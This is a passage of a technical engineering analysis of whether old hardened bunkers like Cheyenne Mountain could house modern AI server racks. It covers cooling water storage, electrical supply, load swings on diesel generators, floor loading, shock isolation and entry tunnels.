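Something similar happened in a huge commercial cave complex in rural Missouri, according to Vastyan, in *Colossal Cave Network Needed Evaporative Cooling*. The former limestone mine naturally stays at 65 to 70 °F. A government tenant leased about 500,000 square feet and cooled it with packaged air conditioners, whose 23 condensers released their heat into the cave. The heat was trapped, said Fred Gicinto, who managed the repair project. After about a decade, some underground spaces had reached 90 to 100 °F, and heat had spread through the walls to other tenants, who complained.

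The air conditioners had moved heat out of the tenant's rooms but not out of the site. The contractors replaced them with heat pumps that release heat into water, then drilled shafts for pipes to two evaporative coolers on the surface. Installation began in July 2022. By November the temperature underground had fallen 22 °F, and by the following August it had fallen 30 °F.

The two coolers have a combined capacity of 330 tons, or about 1,160 kW, which is roughly the heat nine GB200 racks produce. Spread over 500,000 square feet, that is 25 watts per square meter, far less than even a lightly loaded mainframe room gave off. The actual heat load may have been lower, since designers usually leave a margin. Even when computers are spread this thinly, rock can fail to absorb their heat fast enough if they run for years.

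Vastyan says only that the heat "likely" came from large computers and data storage, because the tenant's work is classified. Vastyan's public relations firm represents the company that made the coolers, so the account may describe the coolers too favorably. The explanation is still physically plausible, and moving the heat outdoors would have helped whatever its source.

### Ice, chillers and generators

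Ice is the most effective way to store more cooling in the same space, because melting it absorbs as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 144 °F. The reservoir that lasted 240 hours with water at 52 °F lasted 593 hours when Peavy and colleagues filled 40 percent of its volume with ice. The ice took 250 hours to melt, and the water then took 99 hours to warm to 50 °F and another 244 hours to reach 100 °F. During the first two stages, the water was cold enough to cool the rooms directly, so the chillers could stay off.

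A GB200 rack would need about 15,000 cubic feet of this mixture, or 114,000 gallons, for 10 days. If Cheyenne Mountain's industrial reservoirs could hold 40 percent ice, they could cool about 40 racks for that long. But none of the public descriptions of the site mentions ice, and adding it would be a big project. Ice added at one end of a long reservoir floats and jams there, so the Corps recommends a screw conveyor along the whole length to spread it. The best pieces are about an inch across, because flakes and crushed ice clump together. The ice-making plant also takes up space and has to replace the ice after each use.

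Chilling the water without freezing it is easier. In another example from Peavy and colleagues, 18.8 tons of refrigeration cooled the 302-foot reservoir from 52 to 40 °F in 25 days. Three years later, keeping it there took only 1.6 tons, because the surrounding rock had also cooled. Starting at 40 °F instead of 52 °F lets the water absorb a quarter more heat before it reaches 100 °F. Brine can be chilled below water's freezing point without turning to ice, but it requires more refrigeration, as well as chemicals to control corrosion.

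The Corps also suggests storing heat in the site's diesel fuel. A gallon of diesel absorbs less than half as much heat as a gallon of water, and the fuel must stay below 90 to 100 °F because warmer diesel gives off dangerous vapor. Military Wiki puts Cheyenne Mountain's diesel supply at 500,000 gallons. Even at full capacity, that supply would absorb less heat than one rack produces in 10 days, and the engines would be using up the fuel.

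Chillers increase the amount of heat a reservoir has to absorb. According to Peavy and colleagues, a chiller's cooling water receives about five times as much heat as the electricity the chiller uses, so removing 4 kW from a room takes about 1 kW of electricity and puts 5 kW into the reservoir. If all 132 kW from a rack went through chillers, the reservoir would have to absorb 165 kW, which would take 352,000 gallons over 10 days. Cheyenne Mountain's 4.5 million gallons would then cool about 13 racks for that long, instead of 16 without chillers.

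A GB200 avoids most of this penalty. Its 115 kW of liquid-cooled heat can go straight into the reservoir, and only the 17 kW released into the air needs a chiller, which raises the total from 132 to about 136 kW.

Generators inside the sealed area make a much bigger difference. Chavana reports that Cheyenne Mountain's six generators are inside the complex. A generator that is 40 percent efficient burns 330 kW of fuel to supply a 132 kW rack. If 20 percent of the fuel's energy, or 66 kW, leaves in the exhaust, 264 kW stays inside. That is twice the rack's own heat, so the 4.5-million-gallon reservoir would last 10 days with eight racks. Older engines could be less efficient. The fuel consumption that Peavy and colleagues give for a diesel generator implies an efficiency of about 30 percent, which would reduce the number of racks to six. If the bunker's existing equipment and people really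 gave off 500 tons' worth of heat, and the generators supplied all the power behind it, the reservoir would last about six days without any AI racks.

These estimates assume that the engines' cooling water also warms to no more than 100 °F. Diesel engines can take water as warm as 160 °F, so the Corps recommends separate reservoirs for the engines and the chillers. It also allows the engines to reuse water warmed by the chillers. In a site that drains its water away after use, the water leaving an AI rack at 100 °F could go through the engines next. About 30 percent of the fuel's energy goes into an engine's cooling water, or 99 kW in this example. Warming the rack's used water from 100 to 160 °F would take more heat than that. The engines' remaining heat would still need cooler water, but the site could operate with far less than twice the storage.

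An engine can also boil its cooling water and vent the steam, which the Department says reduces the storage needed for that part of the heat by a factor of 10 to 25. AI racks can't do this because their coolant isn't hot enough to boil water at normal pressure. A completely closed site can't do it either, because it has no vent. The Department describes an experimental diesel for such sites that recirculated its exhaust with stored oxygen, but it was only about 20 percent efficient. Supplying a 132 kW rack this way would leave at least 660 kW of heat inside. If all of that heat went into the same water, Cheyenne Mountain's reservoirs could support about three racks.

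### Warmer water and more powerful racks

A reservoir needs less water per kilowatt-hour if it can get hotter and still be useful. In older air-cooled rooms, the Corps expected stored water to cool the air directly only until the water reached about 50 °F, so a reservoir that starts at 52 °F needs chillers from the first hour. The same reservoir can warm to 106 °F (41 °C) and still cool a GB200's liquid loop without chillers. That rise of 54 °F, instead of 48 °F, would let Cheyenne Mountain cool 18 racks.

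The gain is larger if the warm water stays separate from the cold. The coolant leaves a Vera Rubin rack at about 55 °C. With a heat exchanger that gets within 4 °C of that, the stored water could return to the top of the reservoir at 51 °C (124 °F). The temperature rise is then 72 °F, and each MWh needs about 790 cubic feet of water instead of 1,188, a third less. This requires a slow flow of facility water and very little mixing. The water would also be too hot for a chiller to use afterwards, so any equipment that cools room air would need its own supply.

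The table shows how each change affects the number of racks Cheyenne Mountain could run for 10 days. Each row changes only one thing.

| Assumption | 132 kW racks for 10 days |
|---|---|
| Basic case: 4.5 million gallons, 52 to 100 °F, no other load | 16 |
| 1.5 million gallons | 5 |
| 10 percent of capacity lost to mixing | 14 |
| Rock absorbs 21 to 31 percent of the heat | 20 to 23 |
| 40 percent ice at the start | 40 |
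| All heat passes through chillers | 13 |
| Same water also cools generators that are 40 percent efficient | 8 |
| Other equipment and people need 500 tons of cooling | Fewer than 3 |
| Stored water reaches 124 °F | 24 |

More powerful racks offset much of the gain from warmer water. A Vera Rubin rack at its highest setting gives off 227 kW, or 54.5 MWh in 10 days. Even with the stored water reaching 124 °F, it needs about 323,000 gallons, more than the 281,000 that a GB200 rack needs with water at 100 °F. Cheyenne Mountain's 4.5 million gallons would therefore cool about 14 Vera Rubin racks for 10 days. A 600 kW Kyber rack would need about 853,000 gallons, so the same reservoirs could cool only five.

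## Supplying the electricity

A GB300 NVL72 needs 132 kW continuously, with peaks of about 155 kW. Many old sites generate several times that much, but few of their computer rooms have wiring that could deliver such a load to one cabinet.

### From the utility feed to the chip

The size of an electrical conductor depends mainly on the current it carries:

current (amperes) = power (watts) ÷ voltage (volts)

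The heat lost in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the loss. Utilities therefore send power at high voltage, which needs less current for the same power, and equipment closer to the computers lowers the voltage in steps.

NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes how power reaches the chips in a typical AI data center. A transformer lowers the utility's alternating current (AC) from, for example, 35,000 volts to 415 volts. The current then passes through an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), whose batteries take over if the utility fails, and busways carry it to the racks. Power shelves in each rack convert it to direct current (DC) at about 50 volts, and converters on the trays lower the voltage to about one volt at the chip.

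Large loads use *three-phase* power, in which three conductors carry alternating currents a third of a cycle apart. The current in each conductor equals the power divided by 1.73 times the voltage between conductors. Ignoring losses, 132 kW takes about 2 amperes at 35,000 volts, 184 amperes at 415 volts and 2,640 amperes at 50 volts DC. A single 1,200-watt GPU running at one volt takes 1,200 amperes.

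In HPE's GB300 rack, each of the eight 33 kW power shelves has its own three-phase cable, rated at 60 amperes and 400 or 480 volts. American electricians normally limit a circuit that runs for hours to 80 percent of its rating, in this case 48 amperes. At 400 volts that comes to 33 kW, enough for one shelf.

| Circuit | Usable power | Circuits needed for 132 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 120 volts, 20 amperes, single-phase | 1.9 kW | 69 |
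| 208 volts, 30 amperes, single-phase | 5 kW | 27 |
| 208 volts, 60 amperes, three-phase (as for the Cray-1) | 17 kW | 8 |
| 400 volts, 60 amperes, three-phase | 33 kW | 4 |
| 480 volts, 60 amperes, three-phase | 40 kW | 4 |

A room with 69 small circuits still couldn't run the rack, because the power shelves need three-phase power at 400 volts or more and an electrician can't simply join single-phase circuits to supply it. The Cray-1's six circuits couldn't run it either, because they have the right number of phases and amperes but only half the voltage. Together they could supply about 104 kW continuously.

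The rack has more than four feeds so it can survive failures and cover peaks. *800 VDC Architecture*, an NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes eight feeds, any six of which can carry the load. Six shelves supply 198 kW, just above the 192 kW that HPE wants the busways to support.

An old site may well have a suitable supply elsewhere in the building. Large chillers and pumps in the US commonly run on three-phase power at 480 volts, so a site with enough cooling for a rack probably has that voltage at its main switchboard. The owner would then need a new feeder from the switchboard to the computer room, sized for about 230 amperes if it has to carry 192 kW.

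The old UPS may be a bigger problem. According to the Department of the Army's 1983 manual, integrated units went up to about 250 kW, enough for one GB300 rack but not two. Their efficiency ranged from about 50 percent at a quarter of full load to 88 percent at full load, and the manual advised designers to assume no more than 80 percent when calculating waste heat. At 80 percent efficiency, a UPS feeding a 132 kW rack draws 165 kW and gives off 33 kW of heat, nearly twice what a GB200 rack releases into the room air.

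### The move to 800 volts

A 600 kW rack would draw 12,000 amperes at 50 volts, but only 750 at 800 volts DC. In *From Grid to Chip*, a review of data center power systems, Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) identify current as the main reason for moving to the higher voltage, ahead of efficiency. They estimate that a one-megawatt rack would draw about 20,000 amperes from the usual 48-volt supply. NVIDIA calculates that such a rack would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar and that its power shelves would occupy 64 rack units, more than the full height of HPE's 48-unit rack.

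NVIDIA once wrote that the older 54-volt distribution begins to hit physical limits above 200 kW per rack, but Huntington and Tu now plan to use it up to 570 kW, with liquid cooling for the power shelves and busbars. Their Vera Rubin generation supports 330 kW per rack and accepts either AC or 800 volts DC.

Existing buildings can use 800-volt racks without rewiring the whole site. A *power rack*, a cabinet next to the computer, converts ordinary three-phase AC to 800 volts DC. NVIDIA's first version supplies about 660 kW through 12 to 24 incoming cables of 100 amperes each. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* states that the building's electrical system needs no changes, which is true only if it already has enough capacity near the racks. The research firm TrendForce (2026) estimates that one power rack could support one or two Rubin Ultra racks,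 depending on how much redundancy the customer wants.

Direct current also needs different safety equipment. Alternating current drops to zero many times a second, which helps extinguish an arc between separating contacts. An arc in a DC circuit can keep burning, so NVIDIA's 800-volt connector cuts the power before it unlocks. The AC breakers at an old site may not interrupt a DC fault safely.

The change had only just begun by late 2026. NVIDIA planned to start producing the power rack in the third quarter of 2026, with units that supply a whole row of racks to follow a year later. Equipment that converts a utility's 34,500 volts directly to 800 volts DC is a goal for about 2029. Envision, a Chinese company, already has a system that converts 10,000 volts directly to 800 volts DC in commercial operation at an AI campus in Inner Mongolia, according to TechRadar's *Has China cracked the AI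 data center power problem?*. The equipment maker Vertiv is running pilot programs and technical tests, according to DQ Channels' *Vertiv expands 800 VDC power architecture portfolio for high-density AI data centers*.

The racks that would need the new supply are also late. Besides the reported delay to Kyber, a memory shortage has pushed large-scale shipments of Vera Rubin into the first half of 2027, according to industry sources cited in UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*. The GB300 remains the main product. AC is still NVIDIA's default for all its current racks, so an old site can run today's machines without 800-volt equipment.

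### Why the load swings

The thousands of GPUs in a large training run work in step, drawing nearly their maximum power while they calculate and little more than idle power while they exchange results. They also pause periodically to save the model's state.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports how the power drawn by racks of DGX H100 servers varied during a large training job. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. In the largest data centers, the swings can reach tens of megawatts.

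NVIDIA says the power of a single rack can jump from about 30 percent to 100 percent within milliseconds. For a 132 kW rack, that means from about 40 kW to 132 kW. The supply has to handle these repeated 92 kW steps, even though the average load may be well within its capacity.

The frequency matters because power systems have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges. Below 1 hertz, distant parts of a grid can swing against each other through long transmission lines. Between about 1 and 2.5 hertz, generators in the same plant or neighboring plants can swing against each other. From about 7 hertz upward, the long shafts of steam turbines can twist back and forth, which risks metal fatigue. The power swings from training overlap with the first two ranges.

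Power electronics can also oscillate faster than the computing workload. Song and colleagues cite a 14.7-hertz oscillation at a Dominion data center and another at about 23 hertz on the Texas grid. They note that converters reacting to one another can start instability inside a data center even when its grid connection is strong.

### A few diesels and no grid

Song and colleagues put the peak load of eastern North America's grid at 621 gigawatts, so a 92 kW step in load from one rack makes no noticeable difference to it. The same step can be substantial for a bunker running on its own generators, since it equals 12 percent of the capacity of one 750 kW diesel generator like those at North Bay.

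When the load rises, the engine takes a moment to burn more fuel. Until it does, the extra energy comes from the generator's spinning parts, which slow down and lower the frequency of the supply. If those parts store as much energy as the generator produces in one second at full power, which is plausible for a diesel, the frequency starts to fall from 60 hertz at 3.7 hertz per second. If the engine takes 0.3 seconds to respond, the frequency drops by about 1.1 hertz, which most computers would probably tolerate.

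Seven racks training one model together would be much harder to supply, because their combined load would rise by about 650 kW in a single step. Two 750 kW generators have ample capacity for the racks' full 924 kW, but after such a step their frequency would start to fall at 13 hertz per second and would drop by nearly 4 hertz before the engines responded. The site's protective relays might well disconnect the generators. When a job ends suddenly, the engines briefly produce more power than the site is using, so they speed up and the frequency rises.

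Choukse and colleagues warn that power swings cause more trouble on isolated grids, though they don't test small diesel generators. Two diesels that share a load can also swing against each other. The paper gives a frequency of 1 to 2.5 hertz for such swings between generators in the same plant, which is within the range of the training cycle. Anyone planning to train in a closed bunker should test the actual generators with the actual training job, because a load test at constant power wouldn't reveal the problem.

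Answering users' requests with a finished model usually draws steadier total power in a large data center than training does, because the requests arrive at different times. However, Song and colleagues note that researchers have found this load highly volatile too. In a command post with one rack and a few dozen users, differences in timing would do little to even out the load. The rack might sit near idle for minutes, then draw much more power when several people send long documents at once. These jumps are irregular, so they are less likely than training to drive a steady oscillation.

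### Smoothing the load

The simplest remedy is to keep the GPUs busy with useless work. Choukse and colleagues built a program, Firefly, that starts extra matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity drops and stops them when the real work resumes. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it needs constant monitoring and wastes energy.

The GB200 can do something similar in hardware. Operators set how fast each GPU's power may rise and fall, and the minimum power it must draw during a job. In a simulation based on the measured training run, setting the minimum at 90 percent of the GPU's thermal design power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. In a sealed site, that extra energy also becomes heat, so a reservoir that would last 10 days without smoothing would last about nine. Power can still swing by at least 20 percent of thermal design power, because GPUs can briefly exceed that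 level by 10 percent.

Energy storage avoids this waste by charging while the GPUs communicate and discharging while they calculate. If a rack alternates between 40 and 132 kW once a second, holding its supply at the midpoint takes only 23 kilojoules of storage (46 kW for half a second). A phone battery holds about twice that but delivers it far too slowly, so manufacturers use capacitors. HPE sells a capacitor shelf for the GB300. In NVIDIA's power rack, each 18.3 kW power supply stores 1,200 joules, about 65 milliseconds of its full output. That smooths the fastest swings, but a training cycle lasting several seconds also needs more storage or a power floor.

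Choukse and colleagues favor putting energy storage in the rack. If it is further upstream, all the equipment between it and the GPUs is still exposed to the power swings. In an old building, that equipment could include a decades-old UPS and transformer. They recommend combining rack storage with limits on the GPUs, because covering the start and end of a whole job with storage alone would take a lot of space.

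A site can also reduce the computers' power use. Song and colleagues describe a trial in which software controlled a 130 kW GPU cluster, which needs almost exactly as much power as one GB300 rack. The software reduced the cluster's power use when the grid required it, while keeping the most important jobs running. An isolated site could do the same when a generator fails. It makes sense to stop training first because it can resume from its last saved state.

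### How much diesel one rack needs

A site that loses grid power needs another supply until its generators start, and today's rack batteries are suitable for this. NVIDIA's power rack can supply 80 kW for 60 seconds, and Vertiv's battery lasts at least 50 seconds, according to Voice&Data's *Vertiv expands 800 VDC portfolio for high-density AI data centres*. But a GB300 rack draws more than 80 kW at full power, so a site would need more batteries than NVIDIA's standard set or have to slow the GPUs down.

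Song and colleagues report that cooling can take 10 to 20 percent of a data center's power. At 15 percent, a 132 kW rack and its cooling need about 155 kW, or 3.7 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. The Army's 1983 figures imply that an ordinary diesel generator of the time burned about 0.32 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 1,180 liters a day for this load. A generator that is 40 percent efficient would burn about 930 liters a day.

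Ten days of fuel for one rack takes up 9 to 12 cubic meters, compared with more than 1,000 for the reservoir that absorbs the rack's heat over the same period. If Cheyenne Mountain really has 500,000 gallons of diesel, it could power 16 racks for at least 100 days with no other load, but its water could cool them for only 10 days.

A large generator running a single rack would burn more fuel than these figures show, because engines are less efficient at low load. One rack and its cooling would use less than a tenth of the output of one Cheyenne Mountain generator. A site with only a few racks would burn less fuel with a smaller diesel generator.

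The Army also asked when a site should start using this fuel. When a site that normally runs on public power loses it, the operators may not be able to tell whether the cause is a storm or the start of an attack, so every unexplained outage uses up part of a limited reserve. The manual suggests that a separate peacetime power plant on the site would make such outages rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

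### Power without outside air

An ordinary diesel is an *open-cycle* system, which takes in outside air and releases exhaust. It needs far less air than a cooling tower. Experiments showed that the engines could withstand pressure jumps of several hundred psi, but the filters, superchargers and ducts are more fragile. A *closed-cycle* system has everything it needs inside the site, so the site can shut its air openings completely.

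The Army considered six closed-cycle systems: batteries, fuel cells, fuel cells combined with batteries, nuclear reactors, diesels and Stirling engines. It judged only batteries practical and reliable at the time. Lead-acid batteries had more than a century of development behind them, and the necessary chargers and inverters were available off the shelf. (The manual did note a shortage of data on how well batteries withstand mechanical shock.)

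The alternatives were expensive or unproven. Fuel cells like those in the Apollo spacecraft combined stored hydrogen and oxygen, but each unit produced only 1.4 kW and cost $100,000 to $400,000 per kilowatt in 1976 prices. A GB300 rack would have needed 95 of them. Small reactors were one-off experiments with no reliability record. The closed-cycle diesel was expected to be cheap but still required substantial development and testing. It also needed a chemical scrubber to remove excess carbon dioxide from its recirculated exhaust.

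Parts of this list have since become practical on submarines. Swedish boats run Stirling engines on stored oxygen, and German ones carry fuel cells in modules of up to about 120 kW. The 1983 judgment is therefore out of date, although bunker operators would still have to adapt this equipment and store the oxygen safely.

Batteries were available in 1983, but they needed a lot of space. A 132 kW rack uses about 3.2 MWh in 24 hours, excluding cooling. The manual allows 5,305 cubic feet of lead-acid installation for each useful MWh, so the rack would need about 16,800 cubic feet, or 476 cubic meters. The cells would weigh 200 to 250 metric tons and fill about a sixth of that space. The rest is for maintenance access, supports and room to move during ground shock.

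A current lithium system is much smaller. Suppliers of grid batteries now fit about 5 MWh into a 20-foot shipping container, which takes up about 1,500 cubic feet. One container could run the rack for a day with some margin. Tripling the volume to allow for access and shock protection gives 4,500 cubic feet, about a quarter of the lead-acid figure.

Including the cooling water changes the comparison again, because a battery gives off little heat, while a closed-cycle diesel that is 20 percent efficient puts five units of heat into the site for each unit of electricity. The table gives the space that each option needs to run one rack for 24 hours in a sealed site, assuming the reservoir water warms from 52 to 100 °F.

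| Power source | Fuel, oxygen or batteries (cubic feet) | Cooling water (cubic feet) | Total (cubic feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-cycle diesel, 40 percent efficient | 30 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Closed-cycle diesel | 430 | 18,800 | 19,200 |
| Lead-acid batteries | 16,800 | 4,600 | 21,400 |
| Lithium batteries | 1,500 to 4,500 | 4,200 | 5,700 to 8,700 |

The table excludes the engines and assumes that lithium batteries deliver 90 percent of their stored energy to the rack. Hotter cooling water for the engines would reduce both diesel totals. Even so, including cooling water nearly eliminates the closed-cycle diesel's large advantage in fuel storage, and lithium batteries take up about as much space as an ordinary diesel, which still needs outside air.

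Damaged lithium battery cells can catch fire and release toxic gas, which is especially dangerous in a closed bunker full of people. Batteries also store a fixed amount of energy, so running one rack for 10 days would take at least seven containers of them, while a diesel generator needs only a larger fuel tank and more cooling water. For a site that expects to close its air openings for a few hours, the simplest arrangement is probably to use diesels for most of the emergency and batteries while the openings are closed.

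## Floors, ceilings, entry routes and wall openings

Besides enough power and cooling, an AI rack needs a route into the room and a floor that can hold it. HPE lists the GB300 NVL72 at 3,300 pounds (about 1,500 kg) when filled with coolant. Its base measures 60 by 107 centimeters.

### Uniform, concentrated and rolling loads

Engineers check a computer-room floor against three kinds of load. The *uniform load* is the weight averaged over an area of floor. A *concentrated load* presses on one small spot, such as under a rack's foot. A *rolling load* is a moving concentrated load, usually from a wheel, and it strains raised floors because the wheel crosses the weakest part of every panel on its route.

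The GB300's base covers 6.9 square feet, so the rack puts 478 pounds per square foot on its own footprint. The beams below also support the empty aisles, so the load on them depends more on the average over a larger area. With a fairly generous 28 square feet per rack, including its share of the aisles, that average is 118 pounds per square foot. In a common data center layout, a pair of rows takes up 14 feet from front to back, which leaves 14 square feet per rack and doubles the average to 236. Each of the rack's four feet carries 825 pounds if they share the weight equally.

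SAGE's computers were far heavier in total but put much less load on each square foot of floor. Their 250 tons were spread over 15,000 square feet, an average of about 33 pounds per square foot.

### What the floor ratings allow

The US Department of Defense's *UFC 3-310-01* (2005) gives the minimum loads that designers of military buildings had to allow for. It combines the civilian 2003 International Building Code with extra entries for military rooms.

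| Use | Uniform load (pounds per square foot) | Concentrated load (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 50 | 2,000 |
| Raised floors for computers | 100 | 2,000 |
| Central computer and server rooms | 150 | 2,000 |
| Heavy storage | 250 | None listed |

The US Department of Defense's *UFC 3-580-10* (2004) gives similar figures of 100 pounds per square foot for ordinary computer rooms and 150 for data-processing and telephone switch rooms. The Department has since replaced the 2005 table with newer criteria, but the civilian figures have changed little. ASCE 7, the standard that most American building codes use, still gives a uniform load of 100 pounds per square foot and a concentrated load of 2,000 pounds for raised computer floors. TIA-942, a standard for data centers, requires at least 150 pounds per square foot and recommends 250.

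The 2005 table gives minimum loads, and most bunkers are older than it. The table also required designers to allow for heavier loads in computer rooms according to their expected use, so a room built for heavy machines may be much stronger than the minimum. The original structural drawings are a better guide to a room's strength than any code.

| Test | GB300 NVL72 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 28 square feet | 118 pounds per square foot | Fails at 100, passes at 150 |
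| Average over 14 square feet | 236 pounds per square foot | Fails at 150, passes at 250 |
| One foot | 825 pounds | Passes at 2,000 |
| Two feet on one floor panel | 1,650 pounds | Passes at 2,000 |
| Weight on a square 2.5 feet on each side | About 2,350 pounds | Fails at 2,000 |

The last row uses the 2,000-pound load that American codes spread over a square 2.5 feet on each side. The rack is narrower than the square but deeper, so about 71 percent of its base fits on the square, which would carry about 2,350 of the rack's 3,300 pounds. The rack fails this test, but the floor might still hold it. An engineer has to calculate what the beams can take because the code's standard loads don't cover the rack.

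For example, a beam 20 feet long that supports a strip of floor 8 feet wide, rated at 50 pounds per square foot, can carry 8,000 pounds spread evenly along its length. A weight in the middle bends a beam as much as twice that weight spread evenly, so one 3,300-pound rack at the center counts as 6,600 pounds, which is just acceptable if the rest of the strip is empty. Two racks side by side count as about 11,900 pounds, which exceeds the limit. On the same assumptions, a floor rated at 100 pounds per square foot could take two racks in the middle of the beam, and one rated at 150 could take four. A full row of ten along the beam would weigh 33,000 pounds, well over the 24,000 allowed at 150 pounds per square foot.

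An office floor might therefore hold one AI rack, while a proper server-room floor might not hold a full row.

### Raised floors and slabs on rock

A raised floor usually consists of panels two feet square on short metal posts. The rack is slightly less than two feet wide, so both of its front feet can stand on one panel. An uneven floor can also concentrate the load, because a stiff rack may rock on two diagonal feet, each of which then carries 1,650 pounds. A panel rated at 2,000 pounds can take this, but manufacturers also sell panels rated at 1,000 or 1,250 pounds.

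Rolling the rack into place is often the hardest test of the floor. The rack's two front wheels can put 1,650 pounds on each panel they cross, and manufacturers generally set lower limits for rolling loads than for standing ones. A raised floor that can hold the standing rack might therefore buckle during delivery. The floor along the route to the room can also be weaker than the floor of the room, since the 2005 table requires only 80 pounds per square foot for corridors above the first floor of an office building.

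A concrete slab on rock has none of these problems. It passes the weight straight down instead of spanning a gap, and 478 pounds per square foot is only 3.3 pounds per square inch (psi). Under a rack foot two inches across, the pressure is about 260 psi, while ordinary concrete withstands around 3,000 psi. *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, a US Army manual on noise and vibration, notes that a slab on the ground is also usually more rigid than an upper floor. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes some underground chambers with concrete floors poured directly on the rock. But many bunkers have a separate building inside the chamber, and its upper floors need the same checks as those of any office block.

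### Buildings on springs

The 15 buildings at Cheyenne Mountain stand on about 1,300 coil springs, each weighing half a ton, so even the lowest floors don't rest directly on the rock. Route Fifty reports that the springs can reduce a shock of 13 times the acceleration of gravity (13 g) to 1 g.

One rack would make little difference to such a building. Patton gives a total of 1,319 springs, or about 88 per building, so a GB300 would add 38 pounds to each spring if they shared its weight equally. Patton also describes the buildings as boxes of 3/4-inch steel. Plate that thick weighs about 31 pounds per square foot, so the rack weighs about as much as a 10-by-10-foot section of the wall.

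A larger group of racks could add a significant load. Neither source gives the weight of the buildings, but the US Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects, Shock Isolation Systems* (1984) includes measurements from a 64-by-49-foot platform that weighed 198,000 pounds and stood on 18 coil springs, each carrying an average of 11,000 pounds. Ten GB300 racks would add 33,000 pounds, or 17 percent of the platform's weight.

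The effect depends on how stiff the springs are, which also determines how fast the platform bounces:

compression under the platform's weight = g ÷ (2π × bounces per second)²

If the platform bounces once a second (an assumed figure), its own weight compresses the springs by about 10 inches. The ten racks would make it sink another 1.6 inches and slow the bounce by 7 percent. After the same sudden jolt, it would travel about 8 percent further. Designers leave a gap, called *rattlespace*, around a spring-mounted structure for this movement, and the racks would use up some of it. The equipment on the platform would undergo slightly less acceleration, but this benefit would be lost if the platform hit the wall.

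If all ten racks stood toward one end of the platform, 25 feet from its center, the platform's center of gravity would move 3.6 feet toward them. That end would sink and the other would rise, so operators would have to move other equipment, add counterweights or change some of the springs.

Smaller platforms are more sensitive to added weight. The US Army also measured a 23-by-7-foot platform that weighed 23,500 pounds and rested on six air springs. A single GB300 rack would increase that weight by 14 percent.

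Pipes and cables that cross from the rock to a moving building need flexible sections long enough for the full movement. Putting the CDU on the same floor as the racks would be sensible, because then only the facility water crosses the gap and the hoses to the racks don't have to stretch. HPE sells the CDU's connections in flexible hose or rigid pipe, and rigid pipe would be a bad choice between two structures that move separately.

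### How much shock a rack can take

Neither HPE's specifications for the GB300 nor Supermicro's published specifications for the GB200 include a limit for shock or vibration, either for the rack or for its hoses and couplings. The manufacturers may have test results that they share with customers. Racks evidently survive delivery by truck, but they travel switched off and in protective packaging, so this is little evidence of how a running rack with coolant under pressure would respond.

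In 1984 the US Army noted that few data existed on the tolerance of commercial equipment. Engineers usually estimated it from simplified models or from how similar machines had held up in industry, and only sometimes tested it. Even for equipment in weapon systems, most tests showed only whether an item passed or failed at one level, not how much more it could have taken.

Each part of a machine has frequencies at which it shakes most easily, so a single limit in g would not be enough. The Army preferred a *shock tolerance spectrum*, a curve of the motion that the equipment can survive at each frequency. For an AI rack, the curve would have to cover 18 heavy compute trays, the couplings that join each one to the manifold, and thousands of copper connections at the back. A small movement that an old mainframe would have tolerated might open a coupling or interrupt a link between GPUs.

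If the expected shock is below the equipment's tolerance, engineers can bolt the equipment directly to the structure. Otherwise they have to strengthen it or isolate it. To isolate it, they can put springs under one cabinet, under a platform holding several cabinets, or under a whole building, as at Cheyenne Mountain. The Army warns that strengthening equipment can cost more than isolating it, and a buyer can do little to redesign NVIDIA's rack.

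The rack is also prone to tipping because it is more than 2.2 meters tall and only 60 centimeters wide. If its center of gravity is halfway up, a steady sideways acceleration of about a quarter of a g would start to tip it. Cheyenne Mountain's springs let through 1 g, about four times as much, although a short jolt might end before the rack fell. Operators there tied the original computers to the floor to keep them from tipping, according to Route Fifty, and stopped when smaller, tougher PCs arrived. Installing AI racks would be a good reason to resume tying equipment down.

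A steady sideways acceleration of 1 g would pull up on one edge of a GB300 rack with about 4,500 pounds of force and press down on the other with 7,800. Each of the two supporting feet on the loaded edge would then carry 3,900 pounds, nearly twice the 2,000-pound rating of a good floor panel. The anchor bolts would therefore have to reach the slab or the steel frame under the raised floor. Joining several racks side by side would also help, because a wide row is much harder to tip.

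### Getting the rack to the room

Published heights for these racks differ, though their widths and depths are identical. HPE lists its GB300 rack at 2,495 millimeters (8 feet 2 inches), and Supermicro lists its GB200 rack at 2,236 millimeters (7 feet 4 inches). The 48 rack units in HPE's rack take up 2,134 millimeters, so they would fit in the shorter cabinet. Neither company explains the 26-centimeter difference, but HPE may be counting pipes or cable fittings above the frame. Anyone measuring a doorway should ask whether those parts come off, and otherwise plan for the taller figure plus the height of whatever the rack rides on.

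Both racks are too tall for an ordinary door of about 2.0 or 2.1 meters, and the door may be harder to replace in a room with radio shielding. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-188-125-1* is a standard for protecting fixed military sites against electromagnetic pulse. One of its approved entrances is a metal tunnel at least five times as long as the diagonal of its cross-section, with a shielded door at each end. If the tunnel is no more than 2.44 meters (8 feet) high and wide, its doors don't have to block low-frequency magnetic fields, because the tunnel weakens those fields. Supermicro's rack would fit through a tunnel of that height with 20 centimeters to spare, but HPE's is 5.5 centimeters too tall.

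A tunnel enlarged to 2.6 meters high and 1.2 meters wide would have to be about 14 meters long, and its doors would have to meet the stricter requirement.

The Department also wants the two doors at right angles where possible. An upright rack can be turned between them fairly easily because it is only 1.07 meters deep and can roll sideways on swiveling wheels. Interlocks keep at least one door closed except during emergency evacuations, so the space between the doors has to hold both the rack and the people moving it. If the rack can't get through the personnel entrance, the Department permits a separate equipment opening with a shielded cover.

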